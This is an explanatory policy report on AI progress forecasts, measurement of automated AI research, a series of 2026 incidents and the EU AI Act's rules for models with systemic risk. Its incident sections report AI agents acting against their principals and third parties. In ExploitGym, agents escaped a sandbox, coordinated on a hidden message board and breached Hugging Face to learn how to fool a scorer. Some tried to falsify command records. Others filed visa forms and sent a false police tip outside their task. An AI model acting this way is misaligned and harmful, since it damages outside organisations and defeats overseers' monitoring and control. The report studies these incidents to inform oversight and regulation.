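Some of the later dates came from a new model. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), this model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

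Forecasts that shift by years within months are fragile, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) identifies one reason. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and changing only the one that sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has eight parameters.

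In a mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project partly conceded the point. It now gives most weight to a different measure, coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median values are an uplift of 2 at the time of the update, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Uplift minus one must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

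The new method also has a weakness, because nobody knows today's uplift. Kokotajlo's lower bound is 1.04, from a METR study that METR thinks was biased downwards. Starting from that bound, with the same doubling time, the automated coder arrives in early 2030. The group is reassured that methods based on uplift, time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates. But the same few people chose the inputs to all three, and they say they may have leaned towards their existing views. The group also now forecasts what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government that slowed AI down would not prove the dates wrong.

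### How the predictions have fared

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress in 2025 at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. That figure is an average of quite different measures. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. Time horizons were on schedule against a corrected curve, but a third behind the curve the group first published, which contained an error. The scenario also gave its leading company, OpenBrain, a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, while the group put the real gap between the top American companies at two months at most.

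By mid-2026 the group had raised its estimate of AI progress to 70–90% of the story's pace. It considered the chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate and the next chapter, "China Wakes Up", largely wrong. In that chapter the Chinese government nationalises AI research and gathers its chips at one site, and the group saw no sign of either.

The people who made the predictions also graded them and chose how to combine the grades. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75% for 2025. Other checks need no averaging. A typical run of the group's original model, at the story's speed, has AI completing three-week coding tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026. METR's November figure was about one week. So the story was too fast, but by much less than most of its critics in 2025 would have guessed.

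The story's most important claim, that AI will sharply accelerate AI research, is still untested, because the story puts that acceleration in 2027. Revenue, benchmark scores and time horizons can all rise on schedule without it, so the key measure is how much AI speeds up research. The story predicts a speedup of about 1.9 times by the end of 2026. Anthropic judged in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI was making the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

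### Measuring automation directly

Public benchmarks are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models' scores rose from about 20% to near the top of the scale in 15 months, but Anthropic could not tell from this how much faster its own research was going, so it turned to internal records.

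Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's own models rated the work, and people supervised what Claude led. The models may have rated work by other Anthropic models too generously, and "led" can be interpreted in different ways. The increase is more informative than the 26% figure itself because a constant bias would affect both months, but a change in the rating models or in working habits could still exaggerate the increase.

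Code output is easy to count but hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Under a common economic formula, if coding has a weight of one third in research output, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3), or twice as much research. If half of the new code is padding, contrary to Kwa's assumption, research output rises to only about 1.6 times its earlier level.

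Trials outside the companies have found much less benefit from AI. In 2025 METR decided at random, task by task, whether experienced open-source developers could use AI tools on their own projects. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Another METR study, the source of Kokotajlo's lower bound, found that AI made people 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. However, the AI Futures Project notes that people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

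None of this contradicts Anthropic's 26%. The 2025 trial used much weaker tools, and both studies measured how fast people finish tasks, not how much of the work AI leads. Most of a research company's work is implementation, such as writing code, launching training runs and finding out why they crashed. An AI system can lead a good deal of that while people still decide which ideas are worth testing. Kokotajlo and Lifland also separate carrying out experiments from choosing them, and expect AI to master the first sooner. There is some evidence that AI is not far behind at choosing them. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. However, those tasks had answers that a grader could verify, and the doubt about AI's research taste concerns questions without such answers.

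AI can do a large share of research while speeding it up only modestly. If Claude did 26% of Anthropic's research instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The rest may even take longer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude produces it. Each further percentage point increases speed more as Claude's share grows. By the same arithmetic, going from 80% to 90% would double the pace.

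### AI as a normal technology

The most developed alternative to *AI 2027* is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published in the same month. In it, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and about as gradually. They distinguish three stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can move: advances in AI methods, the development of products that use those methods, and the adoption of those products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Hospitals and courts have stronger reasons than factories to adopt new technology slowly.

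On this view, a high r would matter less than it seems. A company could have a highly capable model in its data centre and still need customers, permits, experimental data and trust before the model changed anything. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. People already use audits, access limits and fail-safes to control systems stronger or faster than themselves, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of control to make up a growing share of human work.

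They therefore favour policies that build resilience, which means preparing society to limit and absorb damage whatever its source, through measures such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better defences against cyberattack. They oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands, because it is hard to enforce and leaves society dependent on a few companies whose failure would hurt everyone.

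*AI 2027* contains a reply to the argument about adoption. The acceleration in the story takes place inside one company, which needs no customers or permits to use its own models and does not release Agent-2 to the public. Slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals, therefore does not delay it. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, if roughly right, suggests that AI companies do adopt AI far faster than other employers. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for what happens after the acceleration. Even in the story, superintelligence reaches the wider world because governments and companies give it authority, and they could choose not to.

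Resilience also has limits. Patching software and training hospital staff help against criminals who use a capable AI model, whether or not take-off happens, but would do little against an AI system that had gained the power to override its operators. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for relying on resilience assumes that this will not happen suddenly, and waiting to see whether it does is a poor way to test that assumption.

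In November 2025, members of both groups published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until something like AGI existed, that developers should be more transparent, and that governments should watch for AI research secretly accelerating inside a company.

### Reporting automation to governments

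Governments currently have few ways to monitor automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It also warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and favours carefully designed transparency rules. Anthropic has published more than most companies, so its choices about what to publish shape what outsiders know about the whole industry.

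*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, proposes ways to measure how much of AI research is automated. One measure is the share of research spending that goes on capital, such as chips, instead of on people. That share should rise if AI replaces researchers, though it also rises when chips become more expensive. Another is how researchers spend their time, since a scientist who used to write code and now only reviews it is evidence of automation. A third is the number of incidents in which AI systems subvert the research or the people overseeing it. The paper recommends that companies and independent organisations track such measures and check whether safety research and human oversight are keeping up.

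Any reporting duty would have to cover models that a company uses only internally. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as release to outsiders, so the British government learns nothing about Agent-3. Someone other than the developer also needs to check the figures. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) is a precedent. It drew on answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its risk report.

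People can agree on what to measure more easily than on what a government should do when the measurements change. The scheme below is an illustration, not a published proposal.

| Reading | What it would suggest | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AI leads more than half of research work, on an outside rating | People may no longer follow what their company is doing | Monthly reports, and inspectors recheck a sample of AI-led work |
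| Research goes twice as fast as it would without AI | Yearly safety reviews now cover two years of progress | Government testers get access to internal models before wide internal use |
| Efficiency doublings keep getting shorter while research compute stays flat | r may be above 1 | A limit on compute for automated research until the developer shows it can oversee the work |
| AI sabotages research or hides results | The other readings may be false | The developer stops the affected work and investigators reconstruct it |

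The second reading is the hardest to take, because nobody can observe the research that would have happened without AI. A regulator could ask for regular trials in which randomly chosen projects go without AI for a few weeks. Companies would resent the cost, but the alternative is surveys, which rely on people's own estimates, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong about whether AI was speeding them up. The third reading needs no such comparison, but developers would have to disclose how they divide their compute, which they treat as a trade secret.

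The thresholds would also have to be set well below the danger they guard against, because reports go out of date faster as research speeds up. When AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, a quarterly report covers what used to be six months of progress. At Agent-3's fourfold pace it covers what used to be a year, and at the 25-fold pace the story reaches five months later, it covers what used to be more than six years.

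## The Hugging Face breach and other AI agent incidents of 2026

Several incidents of the kind GovAI proposed counting became public in 2026. Agents running on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acted on other organisations' computer systems without being told to. The best documented case is the breach of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models, datasets and code. In Bengio and colleagues' scheme, the breach was a malfunction, even though it looked like a cyberattack, because no person intended it.

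### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws on its own. To measure the models' full ability, the company ran them without the safeguards that block hacking in its products. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The research model did most of the hacking.

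In its technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI traces the problem to the spring. Agents in training sometimes got tasks they could not finish, for example because a file was missing. In May some of them began leaving notes for other agents on a shared internal service, which became an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet, and an internal team noticed both developments around then. On the same day, agents in an unrelated research project used the credentials of six Hugging Face users, which they had found exposed online.

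A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later the shared service crashed under the agents' traffic, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day agents were on the internet again and had set up a new message board.

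These incidents and repairs resemble those in GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, except that the scenario's AI system deceives its operators. OpenAI's responders had largely accurate information, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or what it meant.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the live systems that run Hugging Face's service. They ran their own code on 41 of the machines that process datasets, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

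### Who noticed, and who told whom

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through a monitoring system that uses AI to sort security alerts, and had cut the agents off by 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know whose system it was. By then it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform.

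Hugging Face had trouble investigating because commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack logs. Their safeguards against hacking could not distinguish a company studying an attack from someone planning one. The attacking agents ran without such safeguards. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model on its own computers and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, where agents were now attacking the company's research systems. Responders began shutting down the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved on an outside service. Hugging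 Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its models' role the following day.

Accounts differ on when OpenAI learned that its agent was involved. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that two people told Reuters OpenAI recognised its agent's role after Hugging Face's post of 16 July. If they meant the same day, OpenAI waited four days before telling Hugging Face. OpenAI's own timeline, which dates the discovery to 20 July, is more detailed and gives a specific reason for the discovery that day, but the company has an obvious interest in the later date.

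Other organisations learned of the breach more gradually. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts in other tests. It said it was notifying the services' owners. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. OpenAI also reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, though whether EU law required this is disputed.

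### The causes, according to OpenAI

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some probably have no solution. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also let agents work far longer than its products allow, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the board.

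Training had encouraged this behaviour. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received full credit, which made similar cheating more likely. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that cheating and probing of off-limits systems had both become more common during runs that produced the research model. Agents had also begun to share more serious material with each other through unapproved channels.

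These findings suggest that the combination was not rare. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot ensure every task is solvable in training runs of this size, and it deliberately makes its models persistent. Agents had been leaving each other notes for two months. The attack was unusually large, but the factors behind it were normal parts of how OpenAI trained and tested models.

### What METR found

OpenAI invited METR to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR researchers, including Ajeya Cotra, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was published on the same day as OpenAI's report. It draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

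About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some of the work was hierarchical. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents split up its assignments and passed them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with that agent. Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway.

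METR and OpenAI explain the attack differently. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the test. METR found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the required answers without Hugging Face. But they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built a scorer that checked transcripts, and the agents could have cheated successfully without leaving the sandbox.

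The difference matters for prevention. If agents break into other systems to steal answers, developers can help prevent it by storing the answers more securely. If they do it to get around a check, a stricter check could lead them to attempt more elaborate deception unless training also removes the tendency to cheat.

Agents also tried to falsify the record of what they had done. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, METR found that an agent had made one command look like another. These were all small experiments, and METR saw no agent use the technique to hide a large part of its activity. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors read. That is consistent with METR's finding only if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR examined. Investigators and regulators will depend on such records, so even failed attempts to falsify them are worrying.

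### What METR could not examine

METR answered seven questions agreed with OpenAI, covering 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all its evidence dates from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training and the attack on OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the company had investigated and whether its fixes were adequate. METR had not seen OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims, so OpenAI is the only source for its explanation of how training produced the behaviour.

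The investigators could not run the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away, and they had to request data rather than search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had far more text than three people could read, so AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR warns that the analysis agents made errors it was slow to catch. The counts of agents and messages are probably roughly right, since METR traced a sample of messages back to their authors, but its account of what motivated hundreds of agents is more open to error.

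OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's account. METR says any important removals are noted in the text. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis. It also admits it kept in mind while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, though it stands by its conclusions.

US Representative Greg Casar called OpenAI's answers to a list of questions insufficient and complained that the company had not released the logs. Senator Josh Hawley accused OpenAI of leaving important details out of the technical report, CyberScoop reported.

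### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It has since tightened network controls around its research systems and begun training models more heavily to avoid unauthorised access. It also now uses automated monitors to check agents' reasoning and actions across more of its training and testing. The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that giving the models ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

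Both results come from tests that OpenAI designed after it knew what to look for. More alerts would not have been enough, because people investigated the alert of 27 June and let the test continue. OpenAI now addresses that failure more directly with a rule that responders should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The June alert was genuine, so this rule would have stopped the test two weeks before the breach if OpenAI had classed the alert as serious.

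### Australia's Medicare statistics portal

The review that followed the breach found an earlier incident. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament. The agent was doing ordinary research, so the problem was not limited to tests of hacking ability.

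OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message a day and a half later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials heard about it nine days after the email.

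The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 23 September. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), he said the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information. OpenAI had told Services Australia that it found no evidence that patient records had been accessed or any data deleted.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised on 28 September for the unauthorised access and for its response, and offered to help Australia develop ways to identify and disclose such incidents. The company accepted that it should have shared early findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), OpenAI said the agent ran on an internal model without the safeguards of its public products. *OpenAI contrite at Australian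 inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and described new measures to prevent a repeat. The government has set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### Google and Anthropic

Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. It does not say when the three companies found out. Because the laboratory ran the test and Google made the model, either could have assumed that the other would warn the victims.

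Anthropic has disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Fischer and Presta describe the company's report on its models' breakouts as comprehensive. In October, Anthropic disclosed further incidents that involved no hacking. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a test in which a model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government.

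Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia in July. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. Defences against hacking would not stop such a tip, because an agent needs no security flaw to send one. It only has to find a public web form or address and treat a real service as part of its exercise. The police also had no easy way to tell that the tip came from a machine.

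### Comparing the delays

Cells in the table are blank where the date is unknown. In three of the incidents, the affected organisation was itself a public body, so one notice can count in both columns.

| Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Notice to a government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 13 July; OpenAI on 19–20 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face to law enforcement | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
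| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare statistics portal, 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | 23 September, by the prime minister |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies | | | | Nearly two months later |
| Anthropic models gain access to three organisations | | | | |
| Anthropic model files 20 visa applications, May and August | | | | October |
| Anthropic model sends a false police tip, July | Late September | Early October | Early October | October |

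A developer has to detect an event, assess what it means and then notify someone, and each step can cause a delay. In the Medicare case, detection took up to 54 days. Assessing the event and notifying the government took another 29, mostly because OpenAI wanted to complete its investigation first, so the government heard 83 days after the event. With the police tip, detection took about two months and notification only a week or two.

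If the 15-day rule tested against the British scenarios above had applied to all three developers, with the deadline running from discovery, Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks sooner. The 54-day delay would not have changed, and the rule would probably have made no difference to the police tip. To shorten the longest delays, a regulator would have to require developers to monitor their agents closely enough to find incidents, and to report them.

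The delay in the Hugging Face case is harder to measure because it depends on what counts as detection. OpenAI assessed the event and told the victim only one day after the alert of 19 July, but 23 days after responders first found the message board on 27 June. In June the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, so the event was a near miss and a rule limited to actual harm would not have covered it. Even if the 15-day rule had applied, the report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

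Prompt notice also achieves little if it goes to the wrong place. OpenAI's email to Australia sat in an inbox for a day and a half, then took about another week to reach the officials responsible for national cybersecurity. A named contact on each side could have removed most of that delay at almost no cost.

### Why there is no rate

These incidents show that agents sometimes act on outside systems without instructions and that developers often find out late, but they don't show how often agents do this. Developers mostly chose what to disclose, and the public learned of the Medicare and Gemini incidents only because a prime minister and a newspaper intervened. Other incidents have probably stayed private. METR had already documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

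Comparing companies by number of incidents would also be misleading, because a company that searches less or publishes less would look safer. Anthropic accounts for half the rows in the table, but it disclosed those incidents itself. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it went back through billions of runs.

Even the ExploitGym figures do not give a useful incident rate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were at most about 6% of them. But the agents recruited one another, so the attack was closer to one event than to 700 separate decisions. Many of the agents also had impossible tasks, and none had the safeguards that customers' agents have. Calculating a rate for ordinary use would require a count of comparable runs, a shared definition of an incident and some check on how thoroughly each company had looked for incidents.

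The reported harm is small compared with the access the agents gained. Hugging Face lost private code and had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, but nobody has reported an injury, a stolen patient record or a long interruption to a public service. The limited harm is some reassurance about these agents, which were trying to complete tests and had no use for most of what they could reach. It is less reassuring about what a criminal could do with the same abilities, because a criminal would have a use for that access.

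## The European Union's rules for models with systemic risk

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. Under the AI Act, companies with the most capable of these models must look for systemic risks, as the Act defines them, and report serious incidents. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach, partly because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention hacking.

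### Which models the rules cover

The duties fall on providers, meaning companies that develop a model and offer it in the EU under their own name, wherever they are based. Article 51 of the Act covers models with high-impact, or frontier-level, capabilities. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act also presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass that threshold in about 29 days.

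A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Providers can know this early because they set compute aside before a large training run begins (Recital 112 of the Act).

The provider can argue in its notification that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties end once the Commission accepts the argument. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

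The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisory panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the compute used. An open-source licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

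### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks from the model's development. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

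The article does not specify how much testing is enough or when a delay becomes undue. The Code of Practice, which the Commission released in July 2025, provides that detail. The independent experts Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed in summer 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

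Signatories to the Code of Practice can use it to demonstrate compliance, although following it is not conclusive evidence. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties, but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Until August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.

### From identifying risks to monitoring a released model

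A signatory first writes a framework for managing systemic risk and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. In the framework, the company estimates when it will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any of its existing ones. The company then takes each model through a set procedure.

It begins by identifying risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Some of these will not apply to a given model, but the company must always consider four:

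- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes an attack or accident easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

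For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. Samwald and colleagues' list of possible sources of risk includes models colluding with one another. They published the list ten months before OpenAI's agents began leaving each other notes.

Next, the company analyses the risks. It gathers evidence from research, past incidents and forecasts, tests the model, and works out how the model could cause harm. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a label such as "moderate", so different companies' estimates are hard to compare.

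The company sorts models into tiers based on measurable capabilities to decide whether a risk is acceptable. In a made-up example for cyber offence, a tier 1 model finds known flaws in old software, a tier 2 model helps an expert find new flaws, and a tier 3 model breaks into a well-defended network on its own. The company describes the safeguards each tier requires and adds a safety margin, because tests can understate what a model can do. A model that narrowly misses tier 3 might therefore need tier 3 safeguards.

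If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead with development, release or use. It could filter the training data, give access only to vetted users, improve security or withdraw the model. It must then repeat the assessment. The obvious weakness is that the company sets the tiers and judges its own model against them.

The AI Office can check that judgement through a Model Report, which is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. The company explains in the report why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that conclusion. It also provides at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and describes how it uses the model to develop other models and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months. These descriptions give the AI Office some information about automated AI research that outsiders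 otherwise get only when companies volunteer it. Companies generally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if an incident or near miss undermines their reasons for accepting the risk.

After release, the company monitors how people use the model and what goes wrong. It generally has to give independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards and to the model's written reasoning where available. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

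The Code also requires companies to assign responsibility for this work. For example, an executive who monitors systemic risk should not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a checklist for dividing these responsibilities. Assigning responsibility would have improved OpenAI's response to the June alert only if it also got the right information to the people in charge.

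### Reporting a serious incident

Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

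The Code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm and adds cybersecurity breaches as a separate category. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| Outcome | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
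| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The first report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model and evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company can leave gaps if it notes what it does not yet know. It sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns, such as earlier near misses. Companies must keep their records for at least five years from the date of the incident or the record,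 whichever is later.

The Commission has published a reporting template. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Otherwise, a company that feared incriminating itself would have a reason to delay its report until it had consulted its lawyers.

The five-day deadline for reporting the Hugging Face breach would have been 25 July by OpenAI's account of when it knew, or 21 July by the account of Reuters' sources. Both dates are after the attack ended. The June alert came early enough for a report before then, but the Code does not require a separate report for a near miss. A near miss can only prompt a company to reassess its framework or update its Model Report.

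The reports also go to authorities, not victims. If the five-day deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it to the AI Office by 17 August, but the Code's incident rules would not have required it to tell Australia.

### The first information requests

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

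The requests went to more than 30 providers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Some concerned safety and others copyright. Providers that give misleading answers can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The Commission's public tone hardened in September. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying it was high time for providers to "get their house in order". Regnier added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

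In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the first requests to providers of the most advanced models covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

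A request for information is an early step in enforcement. The AI Office is asking the company for evidence, not accusing it of breaking the law, even if news reports call the process an investigation. After receiving the answers, the Commission could evaluate a model itself, order the company to reduce a risk, or impose a fine.

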